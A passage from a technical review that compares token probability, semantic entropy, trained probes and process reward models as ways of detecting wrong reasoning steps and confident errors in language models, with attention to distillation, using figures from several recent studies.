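| Qwen3.5-9B | Persistent | +0.035 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Persistent | +0.045 |

If agreement is misleading in committed failures, it should have done worst for Gemma, and token signals should have helped Gemma most. The rounded 0.78 covers all three models, so it can't be used to test the first prediction, but token signals helped Gemma least, contrary to the second. The majority vote was also wrong slightly less often for Gemma (20 of 196 questions, or 10.2%) than for Qwen3.5-9B (24 of 193, or 12.4%). A single Gemma solution was wrong on 43 questions, about twice as many as the vote, so many of its errors did not recur in most samples.

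This evidence is indirect and comes from a single committed configuration, so it doesn't refute the argument. Self-consistency will always fail on a model that makes the same mistake in every sample, but the study hasn't shown that its token signature identifies such models.

The token signals may be more useful for deciding where to sample. Thoria and colleagues ranked the questions by token confidence and skipped the repeated sampling on the most confident ones. For Gemma, skipping 30% of questions missed none of those on which the majority vote failed. For Qwen3.5-9B, skipping 20% also missed none, but skipping 30% missed two of the 24 failures. A gate could similarly sample again only at steps where token confidence is low, but it would pass every mistake that the supervisor writes with high token probability.

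### Comparing steps with those in correct solutions

In *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) score individual steps from text alone. They sample 20 solutions to each problem, keep those with the correct final answer, and measure how closely each step matches the steps in those solutions. If correct solutions usually contain −2x + 10, a step with that expression scores high and one with −2x − 10 scores low.

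Because the method uses the right answer, it can catch some errors that plain agreement misses. If 18 of the 20 solutions make the same sign error and end in x = −8, the method discards them and compares each step with the other two. The score therefore measures how closely a step resembles those in successful solutions, not how uncertain the model is.

The method has two versions, NIBS and GIBS. NIBS needs no training. It measures a step's similarity to the steps in each correct solution, takes the closest match or the average, and then averages over the solutions. GIBS represents each solution as a graph, with intermediate results as nodes and the operations that produce them as edges. It learns from 2,000 such graphs which steps tend to appear in correct solutions. Once trained, GIBS scores a new solution in one pass, without more samples or a reference answer, so it works more like a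 trained checker than a confidence signal.

The table gives the AUROC for individual steps. GPT-4o labelled the steps using the reference answer. MoreHopQA questions require several facts in sequence. The NIBS column uses the closest match, as judged by an entailment model.

| Model | Question set | Token entropy | NIBS | GIBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MoreHopQA | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
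| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | GSM8K | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | MoreHopQA | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | MATH | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | MoreHopQA | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | MATH | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Both versions do fairly well on school mathematics, but NIBS is close to chance on MATH for two of the three models. The competition problems in MATH allow more routes to the answer, so a valid step is less likely to resemble the steps in other solutions. The comparison with token entropy is uneven because NIBS uses reference answers and GIBS learned from them, while token entropy uses none. The models also had to write their solutions as Python objects, whose fixed syntax may make average token entropy less informative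 than in ordinary prose.

The two versions switched order on human labels. For GPT-4 solutions from PRM800K, the best form of NIBS reached 0.82 and GIBS reached 0.66. These solutions are ordinary text with no graph structure for GIBS to use.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also tested first errors on MoreHopQA, leaving out every later wrong step. GIBS had an AUROC of 0.62 for Llama, 0.79 for the DeepSeek model and 0.68 for Phi-4-reasoning. Token entropy matched GIBS for Phi-4-reasoning. The researchers don't report the AUROC of step number alone, though step number could account for part of any of these scores.

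The results for blocking steps on harder problems are less encouraging. On MATH with the DeepSeek model, removing the 20% of steps with the lowest GIBS scores left 63.6% of the remaining steps correct. Removing 20% by P(True), which was at chance in this setting, left 62.3% correct. If about 62.3% of all steps were correct, then so were about 57% of the steps that GIBS removed, and blocking them would be only slightly better than blocking steps at random. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that 18.7% of the removed steps were correct, which is hard to reconcile with their accuracy figures.

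Without reference answers, the method can use self-consistency and treat solutions that reach the most common answer as correct. On MoreHopQA, this lowered the AUROC of GIBS only from 0.81 to 0.78 for the DeepSeek model and hardly at all for Phi-4-reasoning. For Llama, it fell from 0.65 to 0.57. The solutions chosen by majority overlapped with the correct ones by about 80% for Phi-4-reasoning but only 28% for Llama. When the majority answer is wrong, the method gives high scores to the steps that led to it.

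The need for reference answers is less of a drawback in distillation than in ordinary use, because many training problems come with them. The supervisor could solve each problem 20 times in advance, and a gate could compare the learner's steps with those in the correct solutions. Using fewer samples would take less compute but would be less accurate. For Phi-4-reasoning on MoreHopQA, the AUROC was 0.60 with five or ten samples and 0.66 with 20. But on the hardest problems, all 20 solutions may be wrong, leaving no correct solution to compare the steps with.

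## How the signals compare on the same steps

The results in the last three sections come from different models, problems and ways of splitting and labelling steps, so their scores can't be compared directly. Ni and colleagues computed many of the signals on the same set of labelled steps. They also included two kinds of detector trained on labelled errors, but left out written percentages.

Qwen3-8B, with its long-reasoning mode switched off, and Phi-4 wrote most of the solutions. The problems came from eight sets, three in mathematics (GSM8K, MATH and ProofNet, which has undergraduate proofs), three in planning (trips, meetings and calendars) and two in question answering (StrategyQA and ScienceQA, which has school science questions). DeepSeek-R1 labelled the steps. Qwen3-8B's solutions contain between 1,056 and 5,492 steps per set. For the sampling methods, the model wrote ten alternative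 versions of every step.

The table gives the PR-AUC for finding Qwen3-8B's wrong steps. The figures come from *ReProbe*, the final version of the study. Sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities in a step.

| Signal | MATH | GSM8K | Calendar | StrategyQA | ScienceQA | Average of all eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance (random scores) | 0.173 | 0.061 | 0.486 | 0.116 | 0.125 | 0.278 |
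| Sequence probability | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.483 | 0.114 | 0.259 | 0.326 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.212 | 0.122 | 0.443 | 0.119 | 0.227 | 0.309 |
| CCP | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.452 | 0.119 | 0.235 | 0.318 |
| P(True) | 0.164 | 0.059 | 0.490 | 0.126 | 0.263 | 0.302 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.257 | 0.116 | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.265 | 0.324 |
| Trained head, attention and token probabilities | 0.529 | 0.594 | 0.779 | 0.394 | 0.404 | 0.559 |
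| Trained head, hidden states | 0.558 | 0.673 | 0.785 | 0.381 | 0.553 | 0.604 |
| Process reward model, best on MATH | 0.586 | 0.613 | 0.727 | 0.362 | 0.404 | 0.559 |
| Process reward model, best on average | 0.531 | 0.702 | 0.745 | 0.334 | 0.429 | 0.565 |

### What the gaps mean for someone checking flagged steps

PR-AUC roughly indicates what share of flags are correct. To find 50 wrong steps on MATH, a reader would have to check about 290 steps chosen at random, about 225 flagged by sequence probability, about 195 flagged by semantic entropy, about 95 flagged by the attention-based head, or about 85 flagged by the best process reward model. The real numbers depend on the threshold, since the most suspicious steps are usually wrong more often than the average flagged step.

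The gate in the earlier example reached its break-even point when blocked steps were wrong twice as often as steps in general. On MATH, semantic entropy averages 1.5 times the chance level, while the attention-based head averages three times. Untrained signals reach twice the chance level on only two of the eight sets. Mean token entropy does so on GSM8K, and several signals do on ScienceQA.

Repeated sampling adds little for the extra computation it requires. Semantic entropy averages 0.324, compared with 0.326 for sequence probability, which needs no extra samples. Semantic entropy does better on MATH but worse on planning trips and meetings.

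Part of sequence probability's score may come from step length, because a product of probabilities shrinks with every extra token. Perplexity, which averages over the tokens instead, scores only 0.291 overall. On trip planning, sequence probability scores 0.578, while perplexity scores 0.519, just below the chance level of 0.524.

### Where the untrained signals fail

The calendar planning problems require finding a meeting time that fits everyone's schedule, and nearly half of Qwen3-8B's steps on them are wrong. No untrained signal beats chance by more than 0.006 on these steps, and several do worse than chance. Both trained heads reach almost 0.8 on the same steps.

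The untrained signals do no better on StrategyQA, where they score between 0.107 and 0.126, close to the published chance level of 0.116 and below the reported 18.9% share of wrong steps. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) reports a similar failure on whole solutions. Four signals based on token probabilities had an F1 score of zero on StrategyQA for all three models tested, because the tuned threshold accepted every solution. The paper attributes this to token probabilities on true/false questions looking much the same whether the reasoning is right or wrong.

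However, this failure depends on the model. With Phi-4, sequence probability beat chance on both StrategyQA (0.252 against 0.172) and calendar planning (0.380 against 0.324). Averaged over all eight sets, Phi-4's scores were 0.286 for sequence probability, 0.448 for the attention-based head and 0.474 for the best process reward model, against a chance level of 0.228. These averages resemble Qwen3-8B's. Ni and colleagues don't report semantic entropy or P(True) for Phi-4.

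### How the trained head works

The head is a small network, with fewer than 10 million parameters, that runs alongside the language model without changing it. For each token in a step, the attention-based version takes the attention weights on the five preceding tokens, which measure how heavily each layer of the model drew on them. It also takes the model's scores for its most likely next tokens, which are used to calculate token probabilities. A single transformer layer combines these inputs across the step, and the head averages the result and turns it into one probability that the step is correct. The second version instead takes the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

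To train the head, Ni and colleagues had the language model write three solutions to each of about 10,800 problems from PRM800K. A judge labelled every step, and the head learned to predict the labels. The judge was either DeepSeek-R1 or the model itself, and the heads in the table were trained on Qwen3-8B's own labels. Ni and colleagues call this version self-supervised, but Qwen3-8B had the reference answers when it labelled the steps. Training took about 4 GPU-hours for the hidden-state head and 32 for the attention-based one. Ni and colleagues give the cost of labelling as about $200 in one place and above $2,000 in another.

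Both heads were trained only on mathematics, but they also did well on planning and question answering. Artem Shelmanov, who led the work, says this is because confidence is "more or less universal across domains" (*Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out*, published by his university, MBZUAI, in 2026). But ordinary confidence signals did no better than chance on calendar planning, where the heads did very well. If the heads do measure confidence, it is a kind that token entropy and repeated sampling don't capture.

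Ni and colleagues replaced the input for one token at a time and measured how much the head's score changed. In about 40% of steps, the most influential token was the last one, often the full stop. At that point the model has processed the whole step, whereas the probability of a token such as a minus sign depends only on the text before it. The head may therefore be using information that the model computes after writing an error.

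### What the head's success shows

The model's internal state contains information about its errors that the usual signals don't capture. The attention-based head uses some of the same token scores as entropy, but extracts far more information about errors by combining them with the attention weights.

But this doesn't mean the model's own confidence falls when it makes a mistake, because the head learned from some 32,000 labelled solutions which internal patterns tend to accompany errors, whereas the untrained signals used no labels. The patterns are also hard to find. When Ni and colleagues replaced the hidden-state head with a linear classifier on single tokens, the average score fell from 0.582 to 0.458 (both trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels). On calendar planning it fell from 0.789 to 0.367, well below chance.

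The process reward models, which take only the text of the solution, find these errors about as well as the detectors that use the model's internal state. The two kinds of detector seem to find partly different errors, since combining the attention-based head with the best process reward model on MATH raised the score from 0.586 to 0.613.

Some of what a head learns could also be much simpler than confidence. Its scores might reflect the difficulty of the problem, the position of the step or the style of the text. Ni and colleagues have no baseline for these, and other studies suggest that they matter:

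- *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) predicted whether a final answer would be right from hidden states after only eight reasoning tokens, with an AUROC of at least 0.80. Few solutions can have gone wrong by then, so the classifier was probably detecting hard problems.
- Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a similar network on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It predicted wrong final answers on hard mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78.
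- Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had models write conclusions to logic problems. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for hidden states.

Subhnil and colleagues also tried to locate the step after which the model could hardly ever recover. In all ten runs at 4 billion parameters, a network trained to find this step failed to beat a rule that always guessed the same relative position in the solution. Averaging five networks beat the rule under one of two training settings. The labels may have been too noisy for a better result, since they came from only a few continuations per step. The target also differed from Ni and colleagues' wrong steps, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Still, a detector can be good at recognising failed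 solutions without being able to locate where they failed.

Villuri and colleagues raise another possibility, that the output probabilities already contain the information and the usual methods read it badly. They asked models whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" all 1,200 times, although half of the conclusions were false. But the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for a classifier on its hidden states. For Qwen3-8B, the two AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.980 and 0.989. P(True) uses a similar question and the same kind of score, but it performed at chance on Qwen3-8B's own steps in MATH. For a model, checking a short conclusion that someone else wrote may be much easier than checking its own steps.

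The advantage of trained detectors also varies between models. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used Qwen2.5-3B's hidden states to predict which of its solutions were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.823 for self-consistency with five samples. The hidden-state method reached only 0.669 on a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.762 on a 14-billion-parameter model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used a classifier to identify questions that a model could not answer in six attempts. The classifier beat the entropy of the first token for a Llama and a Gemma model, but only matched it for a Qwen model.

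### Long reasoning and whole answers

Ni and colleagues repeated the test on two Qwen3 models in their long-reasoning mode, treating each sentence as a step. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the hidden-state head averaged 0.447 and the best process reward model averaged 0.427. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the head averaged 0.585 and the best process reward model 0.613. On GSM8K, the head scored 0.535 for the larger model, far below the 0.930 of a process reward model. Ni and colleagues published no step-level results for untrained signals in this mode.

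A signal that is nearly useless for finding wrong steps can still help to choose between complete solutions. The 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote ten solutions to each problem, and choosing among them by sequence probability, an untrained signal, gave the right answer 60.6% of the time, averaged over five problem sets. Choosing with the trained head gave exactly the same result. A single solution was right 52.8% of the time.

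### Dialogue and tool use

In *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025) compared scoring each step with scoring the whole response. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model for two tasks. In the first, it solved GSM8K problems in about five steps each, sending each calculation to an external tool. In the second, it answered a series of related questions about a passage from CoQA, whose conversations average 13.5 questions. GPT-5 labelled the responses, and its labels were more than 96% accurate in a manual check of 100 samples from each task.

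The table gives AUROCs. Self-certainty measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from equal. The last two methods are classifiers trained on labelled responses. One uses the model's final hidden states, and the other is a separate Llama model that takes the text as input.

| Method | GSM8K, whole | GSM8K, by step | CoQA, whole | CoQA, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
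| Self-certainty | 0.649 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.849 |
| Untrained Llama model as judge | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.522 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.608 | 0.750 | 0.792 | 0.919 |
| Trained Llama model | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |

In the conversations, every method did better when it scored each step rather than the whole conversation. A single score for a conversation covers a dozen or more separate answers, so one mistake can easily have little effect on it. On GSM8K, however, GPT-4.1-mini did much better when it saw the whole solution. A mathematics solution is one connected argument, and a capable judge can check it in full.

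The performance of self-certainty varied the most between tasks. It was the best untrained signal in the conversations, but on GSM8K it was higher for wrong responses than for right ones. Mavi and colleagues suggest that the tool's replies distorted the token probabilities. An agent that calls tools may therefore need a different signal from one that only writes text, even on the same problems.

The paper describes using the lowest step score as the score for the whole response. The AUROCs therefore measure how well a method finds faulty responses, not how well it finds the faulty step. Taking the minimum also favours step scoring when conversations differ in length, because longer conversations tend to have lower minimums and more mistakes. If the scores were random numbers between 0 and 1, the lowest would average 0.17 over five questions and 0.05 over twenty. This effect alone could explain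 some of the improvement on CoQA.

Scoring steps helps most clearly when a solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, as 60 of 879 GSM8K solutions did. The trained Llama model caught 60% of these when it scored steps and 37% when it scored whole solutions. Stated confidence in each step caught none. On a private set of questions about clinical notes, a trained model that scored each step reached an AUROC of 0.940, but nobody outside the company can check this result.

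### Ranking the signals by cost and access

This ranking uses the average over Ni and colleagues' eight sets for Qwen3-8B, where chance is 0.278.

| Signal | What it needs from the supervisor | Extra computation | PR-AUC above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head, hidden states | Internal states | Small network, after training on labelled steps | 0.326 |
| Best process reward model | Text | A second model with 7 billion parameters | 0.287 |
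| Trained head, attention and token probabilities | Attention weights and token scores | Small network, with slower training | 0.281 |
| Sequence probability | Token probabilities | None | 0.048 |
| Semantic entropy | Text | Ten more versions of each step, then grouping | 0.046 |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short question per step | 0.024 |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens per step | Not tested |

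Stated confidence belongs near the bottom of the ranking, because its AUROC in Theron's study was only 0.50 to 0.55 among steps at the same position. The order of the three trained detectors is less certain, because Ni and colleagues give no confidence intervals and the best process reward models were slightly ahead on mathematics. A process reward model is not always a good choice, since the two smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters each, averaged only 0.344 and 0.371.

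A trained head is the fastest of the strong detectors for someone who can run the supervisor. It scored 500 MATH solutions in 14 seconds, while the two strongest process reward models took 34 to 37 seconds. A head can also screen steps for a process reward model. On MATH, sending only the doubtful steps to the larger reward model cut its work by about 56% with no loss of PR-AUC. But each head works with only one language model, so a new supervisor requires a new head.

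If the supervisor returns only text, a process reward model is the only strong option in the table. It also carries over more easily to on-policy distillation, where the learner writes the steps. This comparison measured a model's confidence only on steps that model wrote, and a head trained on the supervisor's steps may work less well on the learner's.

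## Errors made with high confidence

A learner can sometimes catch a wrong step without any confidence signal. If the supervisor's sign error leads to x = −8, the learner can substitute −8 into −2(x − 5) = 6, get 26 instead of 6, and reject the solution. It cannot check a misremembered theorem this way. The supervisor's errors harm a learner most when the supervisor is highly confident and the learner would have got the step right alone or cannot check it. If the learner would have made the same mistake anyway, following the supervisor does not replace a correct step with a wrong one, but training still makes the mistake more frequent.

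### Why confident errors cost more in distillation

The supervisor's confidence also determines how strongly an error changes the learner. A language model computes its probabilities from one score per token, called a logit. When the learner trains to match the supervisor's probabilities with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each token's logit is

P(token | learner) − P(token | supervisor),

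and training moves the logit in the opposite direction.

Suppose the learner gives the wrong minus sign a probability of 0.3 and the correct plus sign 0.7. A supervisor that gives the minus sign 0.98 pushes up the learner's logit for the minus sign with a strength of 0.68, while one that gives it 0.5 pushes with a strength of 0.2. The push reaches zero only when the learner's probability matches the supervisor's, so a learner that matched the first supervisor would make the sign error 98% of the time, and one that matched the second would make it half the time.

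The difference is larger with the on-policy training signal described at the start, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. If the learner writes the correct plus sign, the signal before scaling is −3.56 from the confident supervisor and −0.34 from the undecided one. Averaged over both signs the learner might write, the push on the minus sign's logit is about 1.0 with the confident supervisor and 0.18 with the undecided one.

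### Facts the model can recall

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) examines confident errors on questions that a model can answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to more prompts. Both studies used Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and short factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The results therefore cover whole answers of a few words, not reasoning steps.

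The researchers counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly six times out of six, once with the most likely tokens and five times with random sampling. They then put new text in front of the same question. In the first study, the text was either a child's request for help with a school project or a story, with deliberate spelling mistakes, about two students who only need to pass a hard test. *HACK* also used instructions to be truthful, other personas and ordinary requests for help.

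In *HACK*, the models got 3% to 14% of the known questions wrong after text was added to the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses. The content of the added text made little difference. Gemma's error rate on TriviaQA was 3.7% with ordinary requests and 4.2% with the story about the students. The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of the three used in the test of knowledge, which may have caused some of the errors.

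To decide which errors counted as certain, both studies measured the probability of the first answer token, its margin over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that minimised the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Right answers are far more common in practice, so using the natural proportions would have lowered the threshold and counted more errors as certain.

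In the first study, confidence was above the threshold for 10% to 40% of the errors on known questions. In *HACK*, the range was 9% to 43%. The table gives some of the *HACK* results as percentages of all errors on known questions.

| Model | Token probability, TriviaQA | Token probability, Natural Questions | Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
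| Mistral-7B, pretrained only | 17.6 | 39.6 | 11.2 | 20.0 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 22.4 | 28.7 | 22.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 27.4 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 19.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 24.8 | 28.7 | 20.7 | 24.0 |

"Certain" here means only that the score was above the best dividing line, which can be low. For the pretrained Mistral model with the child's request, that line was a probability of 0.5, and about 20% of errors were above it. An error at 0.55 does much less damage in distillation than one at 0.98. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, however, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

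High-certainty errors tended to recur across prompt types. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of prompt types by taking the questions that produced a high-certainty error under at least one and measuring the share that did so under both. For the pretrained Mistral model on Natural Questions, with certainty measured by token probability, the share was 40.6%, compared with 13.6% for equally large random selections of errors. They take this as evidence that high-certainty errors are a distinct type rather than noise. The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because selecting errors by any stable property of the question, such as its topic, would also give more overlap than random selection. The overlap does show that rewording a prompt is an unreliable way to expose these errors.

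Among questions that two models both knew, their errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%. A learner that knows the answer would therefore often be right where the supervisor is wrong, and following the supervisor does the most harm in those cases. The three models came from different developers, though, and a learner from the same model family as the supervisor may share more of its errors.

### Programs that fail their tests

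Code models can be almost as confident in wrong programs as in right ones. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested four open code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of Python tasks. The tasks in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ require short functions, while those in BigCodeBench have longer instructions and rely heavily on software libraries. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its task.

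The average token probability was at least 0.88 for both passing and failing programs in every setting. To check whether failing programs contained some low-confidence tokens, Rathnasuriya and Yang also averaged the confidence of the lowest 10% of tokens in each program. Each cell gives this average for passing programs, then for failing ones.

| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | Share passing on BigCodeBench |
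|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.60 / 0.73 | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 20.6% |
| OpenCoder-8B | 0.68 / 0.63 | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.62 / 0.56 | 0.48 / 0.44 | 0.46 / 0.57 | 8.2% |

Confidence in these tokens is not very high, but it is nearly as high in failing programs as in passing ones. If the scores follow a normal distribution, CodeLlama's gap on HumanEval+ corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.68, and OpenCoder's gap on MBPP+ to about 0.53. Other signals were also weak. Across 17 measures of uncertainty, including some based on repeated samples, the best AUROC for any model on HumanEval+ or MBPP+ was 0.696.

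On BigCodeBench, the trend reversed for CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, which had higher confidence in their failing programs than in their passing ones. None of the programs in either model's top 10% by confidence passed. For CodeLlama, none in the top 25% passed, although a random 25% would have contained about 19 passing programs.

The reversal may occur because many failures are highly predictable text, such as repeated or boilerplate code, rather than subtle bugs written with confidence. This would be consistent with Qwen2.5-Coder passing 71.3% of tasks on HumanEval+ but only 8.2% on BigCodeBench, where it scores far below two models of similar size. It would also fit the finding that confidence in the least certain tokens varies about twice as much among the two models' failing programs as among their passing ones. Even so, a learner trained on the supervisor's most confident programs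 would have received only failing ones.

The unit of analysis here is the whole program. If a failing program has one faulty line, the model's least confident tokens may be in that line or in a harmless choice of variable name, and the averages don't show which.

### Frontier models searching through documents

The evidence so far comes from small open models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested newer, more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Zhipu, Alibaba, Google and Meta. Each model answered 41 questions three times by searching a folder of invented financial documents and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. In the harder condition, the folder also contained many irrelevant documents.

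In that condition, the six models gave 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence, and 120 of these (72%) had a confidence of 80 or above. Another 14 wrong answers had no numerical confidence. These counts use all 41 questions and the original automatic grader, which rejected some correct answers because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". A provisional rescoring of the same condition accepted equivalent wordings, which left fewer wrong answers and lowered the share with a confidence of 80 or above to about 50%. The rescoring is also uncertain, because Sánchez checked 34 answers that it had changed from wrong to right and found that four of the changes were unjustified.

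Both percentages cover only wrong answers, so they don't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Of the 556 answers that the original grader marked right, 539 (97%) had a confidence of 80 or above. The error rate was 73% for answers below 80 and 18% for answers at 80 or above. Low confidence was therefore a good sign that an answer was wrong, but the models seldom reported it.

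Confidence seems to predict errors better in some models than in others. Sánchez reports how many answers fell into each of four confidence bands. Ranking answers by band gives an AUROC of 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.85 for Qwen3.8-Max and values in between for the other four models. Each model gave only 23 to 32 wrong answers, with up to three of them on the same question, so these figures are too imprecise to rank the models. But GPT-5.6 Sol clearly made little use of the confidence scale. When the folder held only the relevant documents, the model gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90, and 21 of them were wrong.

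Sánchez is the study's only author and works for the company that built the test. The models gave confidence scores for their final answers, not for the look-ups that led to them, so the results don't show whether confidence was high at the look-up that went wrong.

### Harder questions and stated confidence

Models' stated confidence falls less than their accuracy as questions get harder. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 for their confidence on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They tended to be underconfident on easy sets and overconfident on hard ones.

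GPT-4o is an extreme case of high confidence in wrong answers. It answered 97% of a set of science questions correctly with an average confidence of 92%. On logic puzzles from a law school admission test, its accuracy fell to 36%, but its average confidence fell only to 86%. Stronger reasoning models did not show the same gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 both solved 97% of the puzzles, Gemini with an average confidence of 98% and o3 with 82%.

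Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, and the model outputs an estimated age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The true probability comes from US life tables. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the true figure was 92.0%.

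LifeEval also produced the study's most favourable result. The correlation between stated confidence and the true chance of being right averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. Some of the reasoning models probably benefited from seeing the life tables in training. An automated judge found clear signs of this in 50% of o3's answers and just over 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it found almost none for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were also well calibrated, so familiarity with the tables doesn't explain the whole result.

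The correlation of 0.94 is less relevant to reasoning steps for two other reasons. First, LifeEval compares confidence with a known probability. Most tests can only compare it with whether an answer was right, which lowers the correlation even for a model that always states the true probability. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, such a model's confidence would have a correlation of only 0.58 with the outcomes. Second, much of the difficulty in LifeEval is clear from the question, since a guess is obviously more likely to be within 20 years than within one, whereas nothing in the text of a reasoning step marks it as the one with a sign error.

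A supervisor is most overconfident on hard problems, where the learner is also least likely to be right alone. The learner therefore loses fewer correct steps by following a confident error on these problems, but it is also less able to recognise the error.

### Why models make confident errors

One possible cause of confident errors is a misconception learned in training, such as a wrong formula that the model repeats in every sample. This explanation fits Ding and colleagues' finding that wrong responses have lower entropy on questions a model usually gets wrong, and the committed failures that Thoria and colleagues describe.

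The two studies of factual questions provide little evidence about misconceptions because they deliberately exclude questions the model can't answer. In *HACK*, the models failed all six attempts on about 30% of TriviaQA questions and over 60% of Natural Questions. The models must have repeated the same false answer on some of these questions and changed their guesses on others, but the certainty results don't cover either case.

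*HACK* offers evidence that errors on known questions have a different origin from errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. Simhi and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of the others. So a model can be wrong with high confidence even when it has learned the right answer.

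A model may also be confident in a wrong step because the step follows from an earlier error. After the sign error, a supervisor can assign high confidence to each later line, including x = −8, because each follows from the one before. This can explain confident wrong answers but not a confident first error, which by definition has no wrong step before it. In Theron's experiment, stated confidence was already above 95% at the first error, so inherited errors can't be the main reason for overconfidence there. They matter more in on-policy distillation, where the supervisor continues from the learner's text and may build on the learner's mistake with high confidence. A direct test would measure the supervisor's confidence in the same later step after the faulty line and again after a corrected one.

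The third possible cause is training that concentrates probability on fewer tokens. The instruction-tuned Mistral model gave about a fifth of its errors a probability of at least 0.9, while the pretrained version gave a similar share of its errors a probability of at least 0.5. Rathnasuriya and Yang also compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of two code models on MBPP+. In OpenCoder's failing programs, the average token probability rose from 0.87 before instruction tuning to 0.92 after, and the average entropy fell by half.

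When models became more confident in their failing programs, their confidence did not always get worse at distinguishing those programs from passing ones, since confidence in passing programs rose too. OpenCoder's AUROC barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.51. DeepSeek-Coder also became more confident in its failing programs, but its AUROC rose from 0.44 to 0.57.

Sharpening the supervisor's probabilities without changing the order of its scores would matter little for a gate, but it still affects a learner trained without one. If training doubles the gap between two logits, the supervisor's probability for a wrong token can rise from 0.80 to 0.94. For a learner that gives that token a probability of 0.3, the push towards it, which is the difference between the two probabilities, grows from 0.50 to 0.64. Flattening the supervisor's probabilities would weaken the push towards both wrong and right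 tokens.

Rescaling confidence after training has a similar limit. Rathnasuriya and Yang fitted a curve that converts CodeLlama's average token probability into an estimated chance that a program passes the MBPP+ tests. This reduced the mean squared error of the estimates from 0.459 to 0.248. Giving every program an estimate of 46%, the overall pass rate, would have produced the same error.

### Whether confidence is concentrated on the errors that matter

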